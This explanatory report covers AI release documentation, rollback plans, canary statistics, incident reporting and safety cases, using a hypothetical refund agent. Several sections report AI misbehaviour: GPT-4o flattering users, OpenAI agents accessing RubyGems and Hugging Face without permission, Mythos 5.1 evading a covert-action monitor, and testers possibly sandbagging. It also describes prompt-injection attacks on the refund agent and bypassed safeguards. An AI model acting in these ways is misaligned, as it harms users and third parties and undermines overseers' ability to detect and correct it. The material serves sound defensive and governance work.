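Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the distinct measurements. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had tested the same model on the same benchmark. In these cases, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

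Independent checks were also rare, with only one party reporting results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A different prompt or setting can change a score, so these differences don't mean that someone reported a false one. They are still a good reason not to treat a single figure in a card as a fixed property of the model.

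The completeness finding is harder to interpret. The median benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the fields, but the tool had a matching description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The other 424 benchmarks were bound to have many empty fields, even if their creators had documented them well elsewhere.

The researchers warn that the completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor". Full documentation lets a reader understand a test, but the test may still be bad. The shop could fill in every field for its 1,000 complaints even if its testers had written only easy ones. This is one reason a high completeness score shouldn't count as a pass at a release gate, and the tool gives no grades or pass marks.

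### Publicity or checkable statements?

Critics can fairly call a card publicity, because the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, writes up the results and publishes them when it wants customers to try the product. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table comparing the model's scores with those of rival models and refers readers to the system card for the methods, so the card supports the marketing as well as the safety case.

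Mitchell and colleagues already accepted much of this objection when they proposed model cards. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy rely on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading results, intended or not. They therefore recommended using cards together with outside audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems. Incentives don't help much either. Five of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from being highly transparent.

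A published card gives outsiders statements they can check. Anthropic released its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day, it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview, and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. In June, two days after releasing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected mislabelled charts and the setting behind one test result. It also replaced its description of a safeguard that it had changed in the meantime. Mowshowitz published his review of the Fable 5.2 card within two days, and in one heading he accuses Anthropic of "gaslighting" readers about a threat model for autonomous AI.

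Readers can also use cards to follow what a company reports from one model to the next. Free Systems, for example, covers 28 models from nine developers, including nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026.

Mitchell and colleagues' second example card gives results for two versions of a model that detects toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and the later one did much better. If the developer had published results by group with the first version, it might have found the problem before its users did.

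This reply is convincing for precise statements about things outsiders can observe. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" can't turn out to be false, so publishing it creates no accountability. Only the developer could find out whether a claim about secret training data is false. Readers also can't compare results over time when a developer changes the test between two cards, as Anthropic did when it added scenarios to its prompt-injection results.

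The shop's card has the same strengths and weaknesses. Customers can't check that the provider deletes their emails after 30 days. But a consumer group could collect refused claims from Polish-speaking customers, ask the shop to review them, and compare the share of wrong refusals with what the card would lead a reader to expect.

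## What must a rollback plan cover?

Suppose a consumer group collects refused claims and shows that the refund agent's newest version rejects far more valid claims than you would expect from its model card. The shop has to go back to a version that works, because correcting the card won't help future customers. That is much easier if someone has already decided what to restore, who gives the order and how to check the result.

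### Restoring the parts together

In a hypothetical release, version 1.6.0, the refund agent changes in three ways (all the shop's figures below are also illustrative). It keeps notes on each customer's earlier complaints, uses a new help-page index, and has a refund tool that accepts amounts in cents instead of euros. Refunds start going wrong, so an engineer restores the old refund tool but leaves in place the new prompt, which has the model write amounts in cents. The model sends a refund of 1.50 euros as "150", and the old tool reads it as 150 euros. That is below the 200-euro limit, so the limit doesn't block it.

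The engineer should have restored the whole configuration.

| Part | What to restore | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The dated version that the shop tested | The old prompt behaves differently with the new model |
| Prompt and refund policy | The pair that shipped together | The agent promises refunds under rules that no longer apply |
| Tools and data formats | The tool code and the format for amounts, dates and order numbers | 1.50 euros becomes 150 |
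| Permissions | The old access rights, with any newer keys cancelled | The old agent keeps powers that nobody tested it with |
| Help-page index | The copy built for the old release | The agent quotes terms that its refund policy doesn't contain |
| Memory | A copy saved before the release, with newer notes set aside | A fraudster's planted note takes effect again at the next release |

A rollback should leave some data as it is. Customers have placed real orders since the release, so the shop can't restore last week's order records. If a customer has asked the shop to delete their details, restoring an old copy of the memory mustn't bring those details back.

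The release manifest identifies each part, but the shop still has to pick a safe version. Configuration 7c1e… paid out when emails were disguised as notes from the finance team, so the shop should remove it from the list of safe states and return to d83b…, which has the fix. If the server's start-up check refuses older releases, as Kliukovkin recommends to defend against attackers, it will also refuse a legitimate rollback. The heads of operations and security could sign an order in advance that makes d83b… acceptable again, and keep the order where the engineer on call can reach it.

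The plan must also cover emails that the agent has only half processed. Suppose version 1.6.0 has requested a refund but hasn't yet replied to the customer. The restored version finds the email unanswered and requests the refund again with a new reference number, so the payment company doesn't recognise the duplicate. The shop should pause the inbox before switching versions and compare unanswered emails with the payment log.

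### Smaller steps than a full rollback

A full rollback is often slower than necessary, and it won't help if the old version has the same weakness. The shop can also take away some of the agent's authority.

| Step | When it suits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the refund limit from 200 to 50 euros | Most losses come from large refunds | Small wrongful refunds, possibly more of them |
| Remove the refund tool | Payments go wrong but replies are sound | The agent may promise refunds that nobody pays |
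| Have staff approve each refund | The cause is unclear | A queue, and tired staff who approve without reading |
| Hand all emails to staff | Replies contain errors or private data | Long delays |
| Shut the agent down and cancel its keys | An attack is under way | No automatic service until the shop understands the attack |

Each of these steps produces a configuration that the shop may never have tested. Removing a power is usually safer than adding one, but it can still cause trouble, as it did with the promised refunds. The shop should prepare a matching prompt for each step and test the combination before the release. It also helps to have one off switch outside the shop's own servers. If the payment company can block the agent's key, the shop can stop refunds even when an attacker controls the server.

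Staff can take over from the agent only if there are enough of them. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's exchange about one problem. Five staff who each handle 80 sessions a day can cover only 400, so 4,800 customers are waiting after three days. The plan should therefore specify which emails staff answer first and what automatic reply everyone else receives.

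### From shadow running to full traffic

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can affect before someone stops it. Qi and colleagues recommend shadow mode and canary release as the final gates, which could look like this for version 1.6.0.

| Stage | What the agent does | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, two weeks | Reads real emails and drafts actions, while software blocks replies and payments | Any draft with another customer's data; clearly more proposed refunds than the current version |
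| Canary, ten days | Handles a quarter of sessions, chosen at random by customer | 20 wrongful refunds; one confirmed data leak |
| Full traffic | Handles everything, with the old version ready for 90 days | One confirmed data leak; a rise in wrongful refunds in weekly samples |

In shadow mode, customers never see or reply to the drafts, so the shop can't learn how a fraudster would react to a refusal. But shadow mode does show which unusual emails arrive, and Qi and colleagues suggest adding these to the cases that every later version must pass.

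They also recommend watching for early signs of trouble, such as rejected permission requests or unusual tool calls, because incident reports arrive late. For the shop, a sudden rise in requests above 200 euros would be one such sign, even though the refund tool blocks them all. Staff corrections are another sign. In a hospital example by Syed and colleagues, physicians at first review every note an agent drafts, and substantial edits count as a sign that something is wrong.

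A rollback plan must name who acts on these signals. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, providers must assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) treats this allocation as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. A shop needs less structure than that. The engineer on call could be allowed to stop refunds at any hour without approval. The head of operations would then have 30 minutes to decide on a rollback, and if no decision came, the engineer would go ahead with it. Restarting should take both heads' approval, because a needless restart can cost real money, while a needless stop only slows service for a few hours.

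The 30-minute limit should depend on how fast losses could grow. In the red-team test, the finance-team trick worked in 20% of attempts. If fraudsters sent 100 such emails an hour and each success paid 200 euros, the shop would lose 4,000 euros an hour, or 2,000 in half an hour. If the shop can't afford that, it needs a shorter limit or a cap on total refunds.

A rehearsal shows whether the plan can meet the limit. Qi and colleagues list two useful measures, the share of attempts to interrupt an agent that succeed and the time from alert to intervention. The shop could set off an unannounced alarm on a quiet evening while the head of operations is on holiday, then time the response until the old configuration has passed its start-up check and answered 50 test emails correctly. The drill is likely to reveal mundane problems, such as an expired key or a missing copy of the index, that can make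 a 30-minute rollback take a whole weekend.

### How many wrongful refunds should stop a canary?

Suppose the current version pays a wrongful refund in 0.2% of sessions and the new one in 0.6%. Over 5,000 canary sessions, the shop would expect about 10 wrongful refunds at the current rate and about 30 at the new one. The actual count will vary by chance, so a shop that rolls back at 20 could withdraw a version that is no worse than the current one or keep one that is.

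If sessions are independent, the count closely follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k wrongful refunds, when the shop expects λ, is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

The chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities for 20 or more. With λ = 10, it is about 0.3%, so roughly one harmless release in 300 would trigger an alarm. With λ = 30, it is about 98%, so the shop would miss about one threefold rise in 46.

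| Alarm at | False alarm (rate still 0.2%) | Detection (rate now 0.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 wrongful refunds | 8% | 99.9% |
| 20 wrongful refunds | 0.3% | 98% |
| 25 wrongful refunds | less than 0.01% | 84% |

Twenty is a good choice here, though a shop that can roll back easily might prefer 15. The shop should stop the canary at the twentieth wrongful refund, without waiting for the remaining sessions. Stopping early doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm, because a count that has reached 20 can't go down. If 0.6% of sessions end in a wrongful refund, the twentieth would come after about 3,300 sessions on average, or about a week at 500 sessions a day. At 5%, it would come within a day.

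The test is much less likely to detect smaller changes. If the rate doubled to 0.4%, the shop would expect 20 wrongful refunds, and the alarm would go off about 53% of the time.

Identifying wrongful refunds is a bigger practical problem, because someone has to check each refund against the delivery records. If staff checked only half the refunds and kept the threshold at 20, they would expect to find 15 of the 30 wrongful ones, and the chance of detection would fall from 98% to about 12%. If one session in ten ends in a refund, there would be 50 refunds a day, and staff could feasibly check them all. But they may not learn that a missing-parcel claim was false until the courier replies a week later, so the shop should allow time for late results before moving to full traffic.

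One fraudster with a good trick could also cause all 20 wrongful refunds in a night. Stopping would still be right, but a rollback might not help, because the trick may work equally well on the old version. The shop can check by comparing the new version's sessions with the other three-quarters, which still run on the old one. If wrongful refunds rise in both groups, the shop should lower the limit or remove the refund tool instead.

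For data leaks, counting to 20 makes no sense. One confirmed leak is enough to stop the canary.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

A canary can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

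OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

The update generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and launched it.

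The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had partly trained the update on. A model that had learned to please users would score well on those ratings. OpenAI believes that training on them, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The shop could easily repeat this mistake. If the refund agent paid every claim, including invalid ones, customer satisfaction would rise sharply, so a canary that tracked only satisfaction would miss the fault.

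OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block future launches, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also planned an optional early test phase for interested users and promised to announce even subtle updates, which it had not done for this one. The first two changes are sensible, but they depend on someone being willing to delay a popular release because a tester is uneasy about it. A rollback plan can help by naming the person the tester needs to convince.

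### People who depend on a model

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice. Such use makes a bad update more harmful, because the rollback restored the old model but couldn't undo the effects of any advice people had already followed.

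Users' dependence on a model also makes withdrawing it harmful. In April 2025, users at least got back a version they knew, but if a developer offers only a different model, people who relied on the old one for advice or daily work may lose something the replacement doesn't provide. The plan should include notice, an explanation and time to save past conversations, if the danger allows. If the danger is too urgent for that, as in an active attack, the developer should still tell users what happened and where they can get help.

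A business can also come to depend on the AI system. Six months after launch, the shop may have fewer support staff, and those who remain may have forgotten how to judge a refund claim. If the rollback plan relies on staff taking over, some of them should keep handling claims every week.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

The shop may have to roll back even if it has changed nothing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

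Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. The checks might have spared American customers the suspension, but not a shop in Europe, where it was already late on Friday night.

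The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that weaker models could find the same flaws. Regardless of who was right, customers lost access to the model and had no say in the decision. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services, with cloud resellers to follow as quickly as possible, so customers who bought access through a reseller may have waited longer.

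Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. A shop could have gone back to its old Opus configuration the same night if it had kept it. If it had deleted the old prompt, or had never tested the older model with its current tools, it would have had to either run an untested agent or leave several thousand emails unanswered.

Another supplier's newest model isn't necessarily a safer fallback. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. An older model is less likely to face such a request. No supplier can switch off an open-weight model that the shop runs on its own computers, but the shop would have to maintain it. Any fallback model needs its own prompt, its own red-team results and regular testing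 on the shop's test emails. For a small shop, one older model and a few trained staff are probably enough.

Anthropic also returned the model in July with a new filter. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it flagged harmless coding requests more often. The shop should therefore treat a restored model as a new configuration, even under the same name, and put it through a canary release.

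### Harm that a rollback leaves in place

The plan should also list the effects of each tool that outlast a rollback, and say who repairs them.

A wrongful refusal is the easiest to correct, because staff can reopen the claim and pay. Wrongful payments are harder to correct, because some customers will refuse to return the money and others will have closed the card. To find the affected customers, the shop needs logs that show which version handled each session. Qi and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy in every trace.

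If the agent has emailed a customer's address to a stranger, the shop can only close the route the address leaked through, cancel exposed keys and warn the customer, who may be able to take precautions. The best protection is to limit which records the agent can read before the release.

Publishing a model's weights is about as irreversible as a release can be. The developer can delete the download page, but everyone who already has a copy can keep running it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A canary stage in the usual sense isn't possible, because even a small group of outside testers could leak the weights. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, then publish the weights after some months without serious problems. This would provide evidence about ordinary use, but not about what people will do once they can retrain the model.

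Third parties may also have to clean up after an AI system. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public site for sharing software, without permission. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had only sought internet access for harmless tasks and public information, but even if that is true, stopping the agents would not have undone the disruption to RubyGems.

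### Deadlines for reporting an incident

A developer may have to report an incident to a regulator while still working out what happened. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines for signatories that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The deadline depends on the harm the model directly or indirectly led to.

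| Harm | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident began. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved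 and a final report within 60 days of that. It must keep the records for at least five years.

To resolve an incident under the code, a company that rolls back a system must also repair the harm where possible, and assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

These deadlines don't apply to the shop that uses the refund agent, but they may apply to its model provider. Signatories have to make it easier for customers and users to report incidents, so the shop's plan should include the provider's contact for such reports. The AI Act sets separate deadlines for providers of high-risk AI systems. Freshfields gives these as 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

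A hasty rollback can destroy evidence needed for an incident report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten before the provider knows about the incident. The engineer on call should first stop the harmful action, then copy the logs, memory and running configuration, and only then restore the old version.

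The law is less clear about which incidents count as serious. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI reported its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office but filed no formal report on RubyGems, and that the law doesn't make the severity threshold entirely clear. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company that waits for certainty could use up most of a five-day deadline deciding whether the deadline applies. Reporting early is less risky, since the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal cautions that this principle has yet to be proven in practice.

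## How do the documents add up to a case for release?

The shop now has all five artefacts for configuration d83b… of the refund agent. Having them shows that people did the work, but it isn't enough reason to launch. The system card reports wrong decisions on 30% of Polish complaints, and the red-team report does not rule out attacks that succeed 1% of the time. Whether the shop can accept those results depends on how much loss it will tolerate and how quickly it can stop a loss.

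A safety case turns the documents into an argument that others can challenge. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, healthcare providers and others have since adopted it.

### A claim tree for the refund agent

A safety case begins with a top claim about the whole system. This claim is divided into sub-claims that together would make it true, each with its own evidence. The case also states its assumptions and the conditions under which it would no longer justify the release.

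The claim "The refund agent will not cause unacceptable loss" is too vague to test. The shop could call a loss unacceptable if wrongful refunds cost more than 1,000 euros a day in normal operation, or if a single attack costs more than 2,000 euros (all the shop's figures here are illustrative). Whoever writes the top claim decides whose losses count, and these limits cover only the shop's money. Leaked addresses and wrongly refused refunds hurt customers and would need separate claims.

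```
TOP CLAIM: The refund agent (d83b…) will not cause unacceptable loss
|
|-- 1. The shop knows what is running
|      Evidence:   bill of materials, signed release manifest
|      Assumption: the provider leaves the dated model unchanged
|
|-- 2. The shop has found the main routes to loss
|      Evidence:   threat model
|      Assumption: outsiders reach the model only through the inbox
|
|-- 3. Everyday complaints cost at most 1,000 euros a day
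|      Evidence:   system card, results from live use
|      Assumption: future complaints resemble past ones
|
|-- 4. Attacks rarely succeed
|      Evidence:   red-team report
|      Assumption: fraudsters use the kinds of trick the testers used
|
`-- 5. Staff can stop an attack before it costs 2,000 euros
       Evidence:   rollback plan, record of the last drill
       Assumption: the alarm goes off
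```

Each piece of evidence also needs an argument that connects it to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case that presents evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. For claim 3, the shop could argue that the agent pays a wrongful refund in 0.2% of sessions. With 2,000 sessions a day and a refund limit of 200 euros, that comes to four wrongful refunds a day, totalling at most 800 euros.

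The argument for claim 4 combines a test with a control. None of the 300 attacks produced a payout, but the true success rate could still be about 1%, which is too high if a fraudster can keep trying. The control limits the loss by sending a customer's second refund within 30 days to staff, so a fraudster can take at most 200 euros per account in that time unless they also fool a staff member.

The other three claims depend on claims 1 and 2. If the running configuration differs from the one tested, the tests covered the wrong system, and if the shop has overlooked a way a loss could happen, nobody has tested for it.

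This case would lapse if the provider changed or withdrew the model, if the shop raised the refund limit or added a tool, or if the nightly test emails set off their alarm. It would also lapse after three months, so somebody has to review it even if nothing seems to have happened.

### One finding, three failed claims

A month after the launch, a tester hides an instruction in an order's delivery notes, the route that the threat model missed. The instruction gets past the input filter, which checks only emails, and the agent pays out in six of 30 attempts.

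Claim 2 fails because its assumption was false. Claim 4 fails too, because all 300 attacks in the retest arrived by email, so the retest doesn't show what happens when attacks come through the order form. Claim 5 holds only if staff are alerted to an attack, since they can then stop refunds however it got in. Suppose the alarm goes off when the input filter flags ten emails in an hour. The filter finds nothing wrong with the emails in this attack, so nobody gets an alert and claim 5 also fails.

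The filter and the alarm each miss one kind of attack in ten, and the alarm misses whatever the filter misses, so one kind in ten gets past both. The shop may have multiplied the two rates and concluded that only one in 100 does, but that calculation is valid only if the filter and the alarm fail independently.

Claims 1 and 3 still hold, because the bill of materials is still correct and ordinary customers don't hide instructions to pay in their delivery notes. But the top claim depends on all five, so the shop has to send refunds to staff until it has repaired the case. To do that, it could stop passing delivery notes to the model, run test attacks on the agent through the order form, and base the alarm on payments that don't match the courier's records. Removing the notes creates a new configuration, so the shop would also rerun some of the old test complaints.

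The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters was a comparable finding, because the company relies partly on those filters to argue that this risk is low. The Next Web considered the gap the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which most coverage led with.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Its tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

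Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

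The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that treats a case as complete only when it has no remaining "defeaters", meaning credible doubts that could change its conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then checked the logic of every step, built its own model of the system, worked out for itself how the system could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. Bloomfield co-developed Assurance 2.0, so the paper's praise for the method deserves less weight than its specific findings.

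Several documents that engineers would expect to find with a safety case were missing or incomplete.

| Engineering artefact | What the published case contained |
|---|---|
| System definition | The models and tests, but no boundary for the system in use |
| Hazard log | Three threat models in prose, without severity ratings or an argument that they were complete |
| Risk targets and criticality level | Neither |
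| Verification plan | Detailed tests, but no link to safety requirements or confidence targets |
| Residual-risk assessment | A list of known doubts, without their size or the reasons for accepting them |
| Validity boundaries | "Immediate successors" within four months, without measurable criteria |

The test results are hard to apply because the case doesn't define the system. The reviewers' own description of the system has 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and the people who can intervene, but DeepMind tested only the language model. The case is for "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

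Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first step of the argument. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers respond with two accidents in which nobody needed stealth. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

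CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because the reviewers define severe economic harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half that. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, which is enough to make DeepMind's premise doubtful. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a scheming model could succeed without stealth.

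The reviewers could judge only what DeepMind had published, so the missing artefacts may exist inside the company. They also couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was just research, but they held it to the standard of a release decision. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

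Reviewers can learn more when the developer answers questions. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version from March. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its own internal review.

### Confirmation bias and shared flaws

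People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence that supports it. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter this bias by setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also advise reviewers to decide which part of a case is weakest before reading the developer's opinion. The shop could give its claim tree to two people from other departments and have each write down their doubts before the two talk.

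Bias can also make several similar results look more convincing than they are. DeepMind's case included five tests of stealth. The reviewers found that two gave meaningful support, two were weak evidence against the claim, and several measured overlapping skills. The case also had no safeguard against sandbagging, which could affect all five tests at once.

To weigh a result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They didn't publish numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective. A simple calculation for the refund agent still shows why shared flaws matter. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Seeing all 300 fail therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of 15. Another 300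 independent failures would raise the factor to about 228.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI tester held back and would have found nothing at either rate. The factor for the first 300 attempts falls to

(0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1) ≈ 5.3

Another 300 attempts by the same tester raise the factor only to 5.8, because that tester may still be holding back. If a different tester with an independent 10% chance of holding back made those attempts, the factor would be about 28.

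### Anthropic's eight claims and its revised rating

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report builds its case on misalignment from eight numbered claims, most of which have sub-claims.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
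| 3 | Severe misalignment that is present throughout a model's behaviour and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low |
| 5 | Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from misalignment limited to certain situations |
| 6 | Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment were unnoticed and present throughout |
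| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient |
| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

Claim 1 matters most because Claims 2, 3 and 4 depend on it. Anthropic argues that it has seen no severe misalignment in its models and would have noticed any. If a model could hide its behaviour, the absence of bad signs would be much weaker evidence, and all three dependent claims would weaken too.

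The numbering makes the case easier to update. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic goes through the claims and records what the new model changes. The evidence for sub-claims 3.4 and 4.4 is somewhat weaker, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 by the time of the Risk Report. Anthropic says that several converging sub-claims support Claims 3 and 4. This is only partly reassuring, because at least one of the other sub-claims, 3.1, assumes that Claim 1 is true.

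Results for Claim 1 were mixed. In one test of covert action, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview escaped detection in 15% of attempts in both settings, but against a weaker monitor. Anthropic concludes that the claim is not significantly weaker than before. That is a fair reading of the figures, but the new model needed a stronger monitor to stay near the old level, so the claim will hold only as long as monitoring keeps pace with models' ability to evade it.

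Anthropic's overall risk rating rose within three weeks. On 24 July 2026, its card for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low. Six days later, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company disclosed the first three break-ins by its models during security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed the Mythos 5 incident in its own testing. The Risk Report, published on 14 August, raised the rating to "low", although it otherwise covered the situation only up to 15 July.

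The September card explains that the incidents had made Anthropic less certain, even though it believed that "our arguments likely still supported a lower risk designation". The company therefore raised the rating without deciding that its argument had failed. That is reasonable, because a surprise is evidence about the analyst's judgment as well as about the model. In the same way, if one of the shop's five assumptions turns out to be false, the shop would be wise to trust the other four a little less.

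The drawback is that a reader can't trace the new rating back to particular claims. The Risk Report does mark one sub-claim as less certain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident in its argument that severe misalignment would be obvious and was unlikely in a model that nobody had trained to misbehave. But the incidents with Anthropic's own models affected the overall rating more visibly than they affected any numbered claim.

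### Paper safety and lighter methods

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from the practice in other industries, where engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers and researchers mostly write about deployment, when they test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found no serious problem. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

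The drift also undermines the reason for using safety cases. Their advocates in AI point to the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that developers can't cite that record as support if they leave out the techniques those industries rely on. The result may be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

Their remedy begins with a hazard log, which lists possible sources of harm and tracks what the developer does about each one. The developer removes a hazard if it can, reduces the risk if it can't, and documents the risk that remains. Unlike a test result, the log would show that the shop put the refund agent's 200-euro limit in the refund tool because a limit in the prompt would be easier to get around.

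This criticism is convincing for hazard logs and records of design decisions, which a developer can keep without understanding a model's inner workings. Other engineering methods may not transfer as well. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect mathematical proofs of correct behaviour to be difficult for large neural networks. Their worked example is an illustration that covers two hazards, and no developer has used it.

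Some critics would rather do without safety cases. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks the format makes developers reason worse and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. Their reply answers the objection to cases written at the last minute, but people writing even a well-kept case can be tempted to defend a conclusion.

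A more practical objection is that the documents and their review take a lot of work and time. The six-month pilot that Bowman describes produced 60 pages, and Mowshowitz puts the August 2026 Risk Report at 186. A three-month outside review that began when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July would still have been under way when Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out.

Anthropic's arrangement is a reasonable compromise. It publishes a full risk report from time to time and uses each system card to record how the new model changes the argument. The danger is that small changes add up. Five updates in a row that each raised the risk by 15% would double it, even though each increase might look insignificant. Each update should therefore compare the new model with the last full report as well as with the previous model.

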